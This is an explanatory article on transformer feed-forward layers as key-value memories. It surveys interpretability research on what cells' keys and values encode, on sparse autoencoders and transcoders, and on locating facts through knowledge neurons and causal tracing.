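# Feed-forward layers as key-value memories, and whether fine-tuning can redirect what they store

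## What does a feed-forward layer compute, and why is it called a memory?

A feed-forward layer is one of the two main parts of each block in a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Feed-forward layers hold most of a standard transformer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many researchers describe each layer as a memory made of thousands of cells, where each cell responds to a pattern in the text by making certain words more likely. This description matters most when developers train a finished model further, for example to follow instructions. Further training may rewrite the contents of the cells, or it may leave them nearly unchanged and alter which cells a given text activates. In the second case, the old contents remain in the model and someone could still extract them.

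A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the text and passes it through a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to it. The vector at a token's position at any point in the stack is called that position's hidden state. After the last block, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by comparing the hidden state with that token's output embedding, which is also a vector. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one.

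*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Each block contains an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every visible position, and returns a weighted sum of those positions' value vectors, with the largest weights on the best matches. The feed-forward layer processes each position without access to the others. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the feed-forward layers at the last token can use the word "France" only because attention has already carried information about it there. Both kinds of layer add their output to the position's hidden state rather than replacing it.

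### The layer as a list of cells

The original feed-forward layer consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple function between them. In the notation of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which leaves out the constant terms known as biases, it is

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the incoming hidden state, with d numbers. K and V are tables of trained weights, each with d columns and some larger number of rows, typically 4d. The function f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Nothing in this formula looks like a memory yet, but it starts to when one writes the product out row by row:

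FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Row i of K is a key, kᵢ, and row i of V is a value, vᵢ. The layer takes the dot product of the hidden state with each key, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. This gives each cell its memory coefficient, mᵢ. The layer then multiplies each cell's value by its coefficient and adds up the products. This sum over cells gives exactly the same output as the matrix formula.

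Suppose a layer has two cells, with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values (2, 0) and (0, 2). The first coordinate of the output is the score for "Paris" and the second is the score for "Rome", so the first cell holds "Paris" and the second holds "Rome". If the incoming vector is (1, 0.2), it matches the first key with a score of 1 and the second with a score of 0.2. The output is 1 × (2, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 2) = (2, 0.4), so the answer is "Paris". Real cells have no such labels, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what their keys and values respond to.

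### Where the word "memory" comes from

The comparison is with an earlier kind of network. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, built a system that answered questions about very short stories, such as one in which Sam picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops it. The system turned each sentence into two vectors, one for matching and one for output. It turned the question ("Where is the apple?") into a further vector, took the dot product of that vector with every matching vector, and passed the results through softmax. The softmax weights then determined how much each output vector contributed to the response. In the notation above, this neural memory computes

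MN(x) = softmax(xKᵀ)V

The two formulas differ only in that the feed-forward layer uses ReLU instead of softmax. Softmax normalises the coefficients, so each cell's weight depends on the other cells' matches. In the two-cell example, it would turn the matches 1 and 0.2 into weights of 0.69 and 0.31. If the first match doubled to 2, the second weight would drop to 0.14, whereas in the feed-forward layer the second coefficient would stay at 0.2. A feed-forward layer can also contribute nothing. The input (−1, −0.2) matches neither key, so both coefficients are zero and the hidden state passes through unchanged. Softmax weights can't all be zero, because they always sum to one. Geva and colleagues call feed-forward layers unnormalised key-value memories because their coefficients are not normalised in this way.

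The two memories get their contents from different sources, which the formulas do not show. The 2015 system filled its memory afresh from each story, whereas a feed-forward layer's keys and values are trained weights, the same for every text. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) makes the same distinction within the transformer, between the dynamic keys and values of attention and the static ones of the feed-forward layer. People talk of stored knowledge because of the static ones. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can state from its weights alone, without help from the prompt, and a large set of fixed cells is an obvious place to look for it.

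Geva and colleagues credit the likeness to Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), who observed in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* that a feed-forward layer becomes a form of attention if you replace ReLU with softmax and drop the biases. Sukhbaatar and colleagues then removed the feed-forward layers and gave each attention layer extra key and value vectors that belong to no position in the text. On enwik8, a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, their large network scored 0.98 bits per character with 114 million parameters, while a transformer with ordinary feed-forward layers needed 209 million for the same score. On a similar test, a version without the extra vectors performed poorly. The switch from ReLU to softmax does not explain the result by itself, because a network that made only that change and kept separate feed-forward layers did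 worse than the merged design.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace the idea even earlier, to an appendix in an early version of the 2017 transformer paper that described the two feed-forward matrices as attention over parameters. They also show that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is mathematically equivalent to a key-value memory with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. The form of the equation therefore cannot establish that a particular cell stores anything a person would recognise. Geva and colleagues tested the conjecture that each key captures a pattern in the text and the matching value favours the tokens that tend to follow it.

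### Size, and the gated version in current models

These layers also hold most of the parameters. Attention uses four d × d matrices, for its queries, keys, values and output, which makes 4d² parameters per block. In the feed-forward layer, K and V each have 4d rows of d numbers, which makes 8d² parameters in total, or two-thirds of the block. The model that Geva and colleagues studied had d = 1,024 and 16 blocks, so each feed-forward layer had about 8.4 million parameters, each attention layer had about 4.2 million, and the whole network had 65,536 cells.

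Most current models use a version with three matrices. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out several such "gated" layers, and the one that caught on is SwiGLU:

FF(x) = (SiLU(xGᵀ) ⊙ xUᵀ)V

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Engineers call G the gate projection, U the up projection and V the down projection. Shazeer cut the number of cells by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count the same as in the two-matrix layer. After full pretraining, the SwiGLU model reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood,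 and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU layers. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU remains the most widely adopted gated form. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) notes that Google's Gemma 2 uses a close variant called GeGLU.

The division into cells carries over. Each cell still has one value, a row of V, but two vectors now determine its coefficient:

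mᵢ = SiLU(x · gᵢ) × (x · uᵢ)

In *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-forward Layers*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024) accordingly label both G and U as keys. If either dot product is near zero, the cell contributes almost nothing. In a current model, the coefficient can also be clearly negative, which cannot happen with ReLU. When x · gᵢ is 1 and x · uᵢ is −2, the coefficient is 0.73 × (−2) = −1.46, and the cell pushes the prediction away from the words its value favours.

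*MemoryLLM* (2026) instead treats only the up projection as keys, and the gate as a learned reweighting of their coefficients. The layer's computation is the same under either naming, but a claim to have trained "the keys" refers to different matrices depending on which naming is used. *STEM* (2026) provides some evidence that the two matrices do different jobs. Its experiments replaced each of them in turn with a table that supplies a fixed vector per token, whatever the surrounding text. Replacing the gate made the models worse at downstream tasks and replacing the up projection made them better, which suggests that the gate contributes more to the layer's response to context.

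### Kinds of further training

A base model is a transformer trained to predict the next token across a huge body of raw text. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses. For instance, Qiu and colleagues tuned Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public collection of such pairs. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, including the keys and values of the feed-forward layers.

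That is expensive for large models, and many developers use LoRA instead, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and to learn a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 1,024 columns. The correction then has about 41,000 trainable numbers, compared with 4.2 million in the full matrix. The inner dimension, here 8, is the rank. B is initially zero, so training starts from the unmodified base model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for one fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 on two of the attention matrices.

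LoRA limits how training can change a memory. Applied to a value matrix at rank 8, it can shift each of the 4,096 values differently, but every shift is a combination of the same eight directions. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention and froze the feed-forward layers. A model tuned this way may answer very differently from its base model even though its feed-forward keys and values are unchanged.

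### Overwriting, redirecting and rotating

The two-cell layer shows how that can happen. There are several ways to make it answer "Rome" where it used to answer "Paris":

| Change | Coefficients | Output | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 and 0.2 | (2, 0.4) | Paris |
| First value becomes (0, 2) | 1 and 0.2 | (0, 2.4) | Rome |
| Keys become (0.1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.1 and 1.2 | (0.2, 2.4) | Rome |
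| Incoming vector becomes (0.2, 1) | 0.2 and 1 | (0.4, 2) | Rome |
| Both values turn by 5 degrees | 1 and 0.2 | (1.96, 0.57) | Paris |

Overwriting means changing what the values contain. If we replace the first value with "Rome", both cells hold "Rome", and no input can make this layer score "Paris" above "Rome".

Changing the keys or the incoming vector leaves both values unchanged, so "Paris" is still in the layer. Redirecting means keeping the values nearly the same while changing which inputs activate them, or how strongly. With the new keys, the input (1, −1) gives coefficients of 0.1 and 0, which brings "Paris" back. When only the incoming vector has changed, the layer is the same as before, and the old vector would still produce the old answer. Training that changes only attention can redirect a feed-forward layer by changing its incoming vector, which attention helps determine.

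Qiu and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the prompt "Eiffel Tower is located in". To make a model answer "Seattle", one can tune the value for "Paris" until it means "Seattle", or tune a key so that the prompt activates an existing "Seattle" value. The answer alone does not show which was tuned. All three "Rome" rows in the table have the same answer to the original question, and telling them apart requires testing other inputs or inspecting the weights and coefficients.

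The lengths of the vectors make the distinction between keys and values somewhat less clear. Doubling a key and halving its value leaves the layer's output unchanged, so shortening a value has the same effect as shortening its key by the same factor. A value's direction is a better description of its content, because it determines how strongly the value favours each word relative to the others.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of change, in which both values turn by 5 degrees. This moves (2, 0) to about (1.99, 0.17) and (0, 2) to about (−0.17, 1.99). Both values have changed, but they keep their lengths and stay at right angles to each other, and the keys activate them as before. The whole output therefore turns by 5 degrees too. In this example, the turn would have to exceed about 34 degrees before "Rome" overtook "Paris". Rotating a layer's memory means turning the main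 directions of its values together in this way. In a real layer, these are the directions along which its thousands of values extend furthest. Rotation describes a change to the whole matrix, so a single value that has moved by 5 degrees could equally be the start of an overwrite. We can tell that it was part of a rotation only from how the other values moved.

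## What do individual keys detect and individual values promote?

Geva and colleagues tested their conjecture about keys and values on a language model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They studied each key by looking at the texts that activate it, and each value by looking at the words it promotes.

### The texts that activate a key

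They drew ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in all, and ran every sentence of the training data through the model. They computed each key's memory coefficient for every prefix, which is the part of a sentence from its start up to a given token. The sentence "I love dogs" gives each key three coefficients, one each for "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each key, they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients.

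Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 prefixes and described every pattern that occurred in at least three of them. They labelled recurring words or phrases "shallow" and recurring topics "semantic". They found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern.

Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. One key in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", in sentences about both football and military equipment. A key in layer 16 responded to prefixes about television shows that had no last word in common. Geva and colleagues checked the shift from shallow to semantic patterns without human labels by deleting single tokens from the strongest prefixes of 1,600 keys. Deleting the last token changed the coefficient more than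 deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

The paper lists all 25 prefixes for one key in layer 5, which helps show what counts as a "pattern". Of these, 21 end in the word "press", including prefixes where a player presses a button, somebody talks to the press, and a wrestler performs a "Gorilla press". Four prefixes, including three of those 21, are about news. Another three fit neither pattern. Two of them end in "switched", but a pattern needs at least three examples to count. This key mostly detects the word "press" and, more weakly, its news-related meaning.

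These labels describe a cell only at its most active. The 25 prefixes that activate it most strongly, out of a corpus of 100 million tokens, may be unlike the thousands that activate it moderately. Only one person labelled each key, so there is no measure of how closely two people would have agreed. *MemoryLLM* raises the more basic problem that keys are compared with hidden states rather than text. Hidden states depend on context, so the same word can match a key in one sentence and not in another. Researchers have to work out what pattern a key detects afterwards by searching through examples, which is laborious.

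### Reading a value as a list of words

A value has as many numbers as the hidden state, so one can treat it as if it were the model's final hidden state and score every word in the vocabulary against it. This is vocabulary projection:

pᵢ = softmax(Evᵢ)

E is the matrix of output embeddings, and pᵢ gives a probability for each word. The model multiplies the value by its memory coefficient first, so these probabilities are not its actual predictions. The ranking of the words is more reliable, because a positive coefficient scales all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. A negative coefficient, which gated layers allow, reverses the order.

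If a cell stores a pattern and the word expected to follow it, the top word of its value should match the word that follows the texts that activate its key. Geva and colleagues tested this for every cell in the model by taking the prefix that activated the key most and comparing the next word in that text with the value's top word. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%.

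A random guess from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000 words would match only 0.0004% of the time, so 3.5% is thousands of times better than chance. It is still low, since it means the top word is right for only about 143 of the 4,096 cells in a layer. Chance is also an easy baseline to beat, because always guessing "the" would be right several percent of the time in ordinary English. But the test is strict, because a sentence can have many reasonable continuations and a value that ranks the actual next word second still counts as a miss. The actual next word did tend to rank higher in the upper layers, even where it did not come first.

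Some cells fit the account very well. One value in layer 15 has "part" as its top word, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 prefixes that most activated its key, such as "owing in large". Another value's top word is "each", which was the next word in 68% of its prefixes. Geva and colleagues found these by looking at the 100 values that gave the highest probability to a single word, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. Even in this favourable group, only 46 values had a top word that matched the next word in at least one of their 50 prefixes.

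Agreement may be near zero in the lower layers because the values there have little to do with the next word, or because vocabulary projection is the wrong way to read them. The projection assumes that all layers represent words in the same way as the last one. Geva and colleagues call this assumption naive and suggest that the lower layers may use a different representation. The many layers that follow could also use an early value as input for something else before it affects the output. So the result shows that this method cannot predict the next word from early cells, but not that those cells store nothing.

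### Combining many cells

Even a cell with a clear meaning rarely determines the answer by itself. Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 new prefixes through the model and found that 10% to 50% of the cells in a layer had a coefficient above zero, or roughly 400 to 2,000 cells at once. In every layer, the top word of the layer's output matched no cell's top word for at least about 68% of prefixes.

A layer's top word can be one that none of its cells ranks first. Suppose one cell's value gives "Paris" a score of 2 and "city" 1.5, and another's gives "Rome" 2 and "city" 1.5. If both cells have a coefficient of 1, the totals are 2 for "Paris", 2 for "Rome" and 3 for "city", so the layer's top word is "city". When a cell's top word did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues take this as a hint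 that single cells may store very common patterns on their own, while other predictions need many cells.

Each layer in turn adds its output to the hidden state. Vocabulary projection also works on the hidden state between layers, showing which word the model would output if it stopped there. For about a third of the prefixes, the final answer already ranked first in the bottom few layers, and that share grew quickly from layer 10 onwards. A feed-forward layer usually ranked a different word first than the incoming hidden state did, but adding its output seldom changed the top word. When the top word did change, the new one was usually a compromise that neither the layer nor the incoming hidden state had ranked first.

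In 100 such changes at the last layer, 34 replaced a word with a related one, such as "gastric" with "stomach". The other 66 replaced a word with one of quite different meaning, such as "people" with "same". Geva and colleagues guessed that a feed-forward layer might work as a veto, lowering the probability of the leading word so that another could overtake it.

### Values that promote concepts

A follow-up by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, gave evidence against the veto idea and a better description of what values contain. They looked at the top 30 words of each value instead of only the first, sampling ten values per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. Graduate students looked for any theme that at least four of the 30 words shared.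 One GPT-2 value had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top. Others had units of measurement, or words like "which" and "whose".

People can find themes in almost any list, so the students also labelled the top words of random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top words of real values belonged to a theme, against 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. Random vectors therefore account for about two-fifths of the apparent structure in both models. The difference is relatively larger for themes based on meaning, which covered 24.9% of the top words of real values in GPT-2 and 4% for random vectors.

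Themes appeared in all layers, including the lower ones, where a value's top word did not match the next word in the text. Vocabulary projection is therefore still informative in the lower layers, since a value there may favour food words as a group without predicting which word comes next. Labelling took 8.5 minutes per value, and the students had to judge word fragments and ambiguous words without any context. Geva and colleagues think the students missed some concepts for this reason.

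The output of a whole layer was harder to interpret than its parts. Excluding common function words and punctuation, themes covered only 19.7% of the top words in the Wikipedia model's layer outputs and 11.8% in GPT-2's. This supports analysing the layer cell by cell, although combinations of values may have meanings that no single value has. Studies of instruction tuning can avoid this problem by comparing the main directions of the whole value matrix.

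To test the veto idea, the researchers worked out what one cell does to the probability of one word. Before the softmax divides by the total, adding the cell's contribution multiplies the probability of word w by

exp(mᵢ(e_w · vᵢ))

where e_w is the word's output embedding. Only the coefficient mᵢ changes with the text. If a cell's score mᵢ(e_w · vᵢ) is 1.2 for "Paris" and 0 for "Rome", the cell makes "Paris" about 3.3 times as likely relative to "Rome" as it was before.

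They then ran 2,000 texts through the Wikipedia model and a larger, 24-layer GPT-2, and looked at the ten cells that contributed most in each layer. When a layer moved the model's final answer to the top, the highest score any of the ten cells gave it averaged 1.2 in the Wikipedia model and 8.5 in GPT-2. When a layer displaced the leading word, the ten cells' mean score for that word was close to zero (−0.01 in the Wikipedia model and 0.1 in GPT-2). Words mostly lost first place because the cells pushed other words up.

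In the last few layers, however, some cells did sharply lower the leading word's score. Nearly all of these extreme scores came from a small set of cells, 1.1% in the Wikipedia model and 1.7% in GPT-2. Many of these cells favour rare words that have no chance of ranking first, so activating them doesn't change the top of the ranking. They tend to be active when the text is very short or the next token is obvious, such as a full stop at the end of a sentence.

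If these readings of the values are right, activating a value should change the text in a predictable way. Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 values whose top words were positive, such as "safe" and "thank", and set their coefficients to 3 for every input. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, the share of toxic outputs fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and its perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they let an automatic toxicity grader choose the ten values, toxicity fell only to 52.7%, so the method depends a lot on which values one picks.

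Each value's top words had suggested what it does, and this experiment confirmed it by changing the cells and observing the output. Researchers have since run similar causal tests on stored facts. The experiment is also a clear case of redirecting, because it changed no values and the toxic content remained in the model.

### Cells with several meanings

The main objection to interpreting cells one at a time is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers usually call a cell a neuron, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for examining and changing models, defines as a key paired with its value.

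In *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on keys with two code models, CodeGen and PolyCoder, each with 2.7 billion parameters, using files in Python, Java and Go. Keys in lower layers mostly responded to keywords such as "frame", and those in higher layers to ideas such as image processing, much as in the Wikipedia model. But the strongest triggers of one key in layer 29 of CodeGen included a line that read data from a buffer, one that described the dimensions of an image and one that declared a class for testing a profile page. Haider and colleagues found no common theme. They chose keys by searching for particular programming libraries and concepts, so their examples don't show how common such keys are.

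Mixed cells also occur in models of speech. In *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) identified feed-forward cells that respond to particular speech sounds, to the speaker's gender or to pitch. Many cells for gender were also cells for pitch, as expected, since the two are correlated. The cells were still useful as units despite their mixed meanings. When Lin and colleagues set the values of the cells specific to female speakers to zero in a model fine-tuned to identify speakers, the error rate rose by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men.

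A common explanation for polysemantic cells is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving each concept its own direction, provided that few concepts are present at once. For example, only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but three can be 120 degrees apart. If only one of the three concepts is present, the vector's direction still identifies it. But each coordinate changes with at least two of the concepts, so a single coordinate reflects a mixture of them.

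### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If the hypothesis is right, one should look for the directions and not the cells. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train for this purpose. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the early applications to language models. The autoencoder takes a vector x from inside the model, such as the output of a feed-forward layer, and tries to rebuild it from a few parts:

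z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, which drives most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The autoencoder often has 16 to 64 times as many features as x has dimensions, so in principle each concept can have its own feature.

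An autoencoder has the same form as a feed-forward layer, with the rows of W₁ as keys and the columns of W₂ as values. A transcoder is even more like a feed-forward layer because it learns to predict the layer's output from its input, again with few active features. Researchers can therefore replace the layer with a transcoder when they analyse the model.

### Scoring the original cells against the remedy

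Researchers had spent several years building these substitutes, but few had checked whether they were easier to interpret than the layer's own cells. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this comparison on five models. They treated each memory coefficient as a feature and scored it with SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. They also tried a version that keeps only the ten most active cells at each token and sets the rest to zero. These are the results for layer 13 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with the number of features that a human reader could interpret in the last column:

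| Source of the features | Sparse probing | Automatic description | Interpretable to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original cells | 0.827 | 0.710 | 14 of 50 |
| Original cells, ten most active only | 0.768 | 0.772 | 18 of 50 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.846 | 0.782 | 15 of 50 |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | 0.790 | 27 of 50 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.798 | 0.679 | not tested |

Sparse probing tests whether a few features can identify a property of a text, such as positive sentiment. It selects the features whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the property, trains a simple classifier on them, and measures its accuracy on new texts. The original cells scored 0.827 and the autoencoder 0.846, so both appear highly and almost equally accurate.

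The untrained transformer in the last row has random weights and has learned nothing, yet its cells scored 0.798. Different words still produce different activations under random weights, and the classifier can use those differences to recognise the text. Most of the original cells' 0.827 is therefore available without any stored knowledge. Training can account for at most the part above 0.798, which is 0.029 for the original cells and 0.048 for the autoencoder. The reported uncertainty on the original cells' and autoencoder's scores is about 0.16 each, far larger than these gaps. In Llama-3.1-8B, the original cells scored 0.876, the autoencoder 0.879 and the untrained transformer 0.837.

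So the near tie is weak evidence that the original cells are good units of meaning. It is better evidence that the autoencoders' advantage is unproven, because they were also expected to do much better than random weights and did not.

In automatic description, a language model reads texts that activate a feature, writes a short summary, and then uses the summary to predict which new texts will activate it. Autoencoders had a clearer lead over the original cells on this test, but most of it disappeared when Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active cells. The original cells scored 0.710 and the untrained ones 0.679, so an easily described pattern in the texts that strongly activate a cell is not enough alone to show that the cell learned the pattern. This caution also applies to the 160 labelled keys in the Wikipedia model.

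The original cells did better than the autoencoder on absorption, a measure of how often a simple concept, such as a word's first letter, is spread over several features. They scored 0.000 and the autoencoder scored 0.087 (lower is better). But the untrained transformer also scored well, at 0.007, so this test has a similar weakness.

Other experiments found the same problem with the autoencoders themselves. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models of up to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features often scored similarly for the trained and random models. But features from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later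 layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself has a sparse structure, which a random network may preserve.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model, keeping parts of it at or near random values and training the rest. These versions scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. In a second experiment, they built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs reconstructed the data well, capturing about 71% of its variation, but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The best design recovered 43%.

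### What a human reader could make of them

To get scores that did not depend on a classifier, Ye and colleagues also had one author read the ten texts that most activated each of 200 features, 50 from each source. The reader did not know which source a feature came from. Of the 50 original cells, eight responded to a concept, six to something superficial such as a particular word, and 36 to nothing recognisable. The counts for the autoencoder's features were almost the same, at nine, six and 35. The transcoder had more interpretable features, 27, but 16 of them responded to something superficial.

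Ye and colleagues' reader could identify no meaning for 72% of the Gemma cells, whereas the students found a pattern for every key in the Wikipedia model. The different tests may explain some of this gap. The students could report a pattern if it occurred in three of 25 texts, and they could report several for the same key. The reader had to put the whole feature into one category, so a polysemantic cell could pass the students' test and fail this one. The models also differ in size, training data and type of feed-forward layer, and samples of 50 with a single reader give imprecise estimates. Still, the 72% figure makes "each cell stores one readable memory" a poor summary of this Gemma layer.

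### Do the substitutes find the same features?

Although the two methods scored equally, they mostly found different things. Ye and colleagues compared the value of every cell in the layer with the output direction of every transcoder feature, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Only 527 of the 9,216 cells (5.7%) had a match above 0.9. For 41% of the cells and 66% of the transcoder features, the best match was below 0.3.

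Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had split mixed cells into cleaner parts, which would then point in new directions, or had produced features that the layer does not use. In further samples, 23 of 50 closely matched features had a recognisable meaning, compared with nine of 50 cells that had no match.

More recent evidence is more favorable to the original cells. Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and looked for features whose input and output weights both closely matched those of a single cell (similarity above 0.7). These made up a substantial share of the active features in late layers. This is compatible with the result from Ye and colleagues, who counted all features in one middle layer and required a closer match. Piotrowski also found that features without a matching cell varied more between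 training runs and stayed closer to their random starting values. They therefore seem more like products of the transcoder's training than parts of the model, though some may reflect structure that the model uses but no single cell captures.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers should do as much as they can with the original cells before turning to trained substitutes. It finds that relatively few cells are enough to describe a circuit, the set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. But a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many cells for a person to interpret easily, and the paper calls for better ways to group them.

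## Are facts stored in the feed-forward layers?

A cell that is active whenever a fact comes up does not necessarily supply that fact. Suppose one cell responds strongly to sentences that give Dublin as the capital of Ireland. It may add "Dublin" to the prediction, or it may only respond to mentions of capital cities while other parts of the model supply the name. Knowing which texts activate the cell doesn't show which explanation is right, so researchers change the cell and check whether the model's answer changes too.

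### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, did this with BERT-base, an early Google model that fills in blanks in a text. It has 12 feed-forward layers with 3,072 cells each. They wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. They then scored every cell's contribution to the right answer:

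Attr(i) = m̄ᵢ ∫₀¹ P′(αm̄ᵢ) dα

Here m̄ᵢ is the cell's normal memory coefficient, P(m) is the probability of the right answer when the cell's coefficient is m, and P′ is the slope of P. They approximated the integral by raising the coefficient from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and adding up the effects. The exact integral equals P(m̄ᵢ) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the right answer falls when that one cell is turned off.

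For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then discarded any that did not recur across most rewordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact across 27,738 facts. That average tells us little about how many neurons store a fact, because the study adjusted the cut-off for recurrence until the average fell between two and five.

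Setting these cells to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their coefficients raised it by 31%. Dai and colleagues also zeroed cells chosen just for their high coefficients. This lowered the probability by only 1.5%, so the most active cells were mostly not the ones that produced the answer. The 29% drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score used to pick the first set of cells already measures almost the same effect.

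Other tests were more independent. The cells had an average coefficient of 0.485 on new web sentences that contained both the subject and the object, and 0.019 on those that contained only the subject. The cells for Ireland's capital averaged 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on a sentence that praised Dublin as a destination in Ireland. So the cells responded to the relation as well as to the two names.

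Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the values of these cells. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from each value and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random cells. In another experiment, they set 20 values associated with birthplaces to zero, which roughly doubled perplexity on prompts about birthplaces and raised it by 1.1% on other relations. These cells clearly affect BERT's recall of facts, but if four cells held a whole fact, editing them should work more than a third of the time.

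### Tracing the Space Needle

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), looked for facts at the level of layers. They mainly used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and their running example was the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

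1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's name, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace one hidden state with its saved copy from the clean run.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the third run, the restored state carried enough information to recover it. The effect of a state is therefore

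P("Seattle" with noise and the state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

In one such trace from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state recovered up to 8.7 of those points. Recovery was largest around layer 15, at the last token of the subject, where the model has first seen the complete name. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention had larger effects at the end of the prompt.

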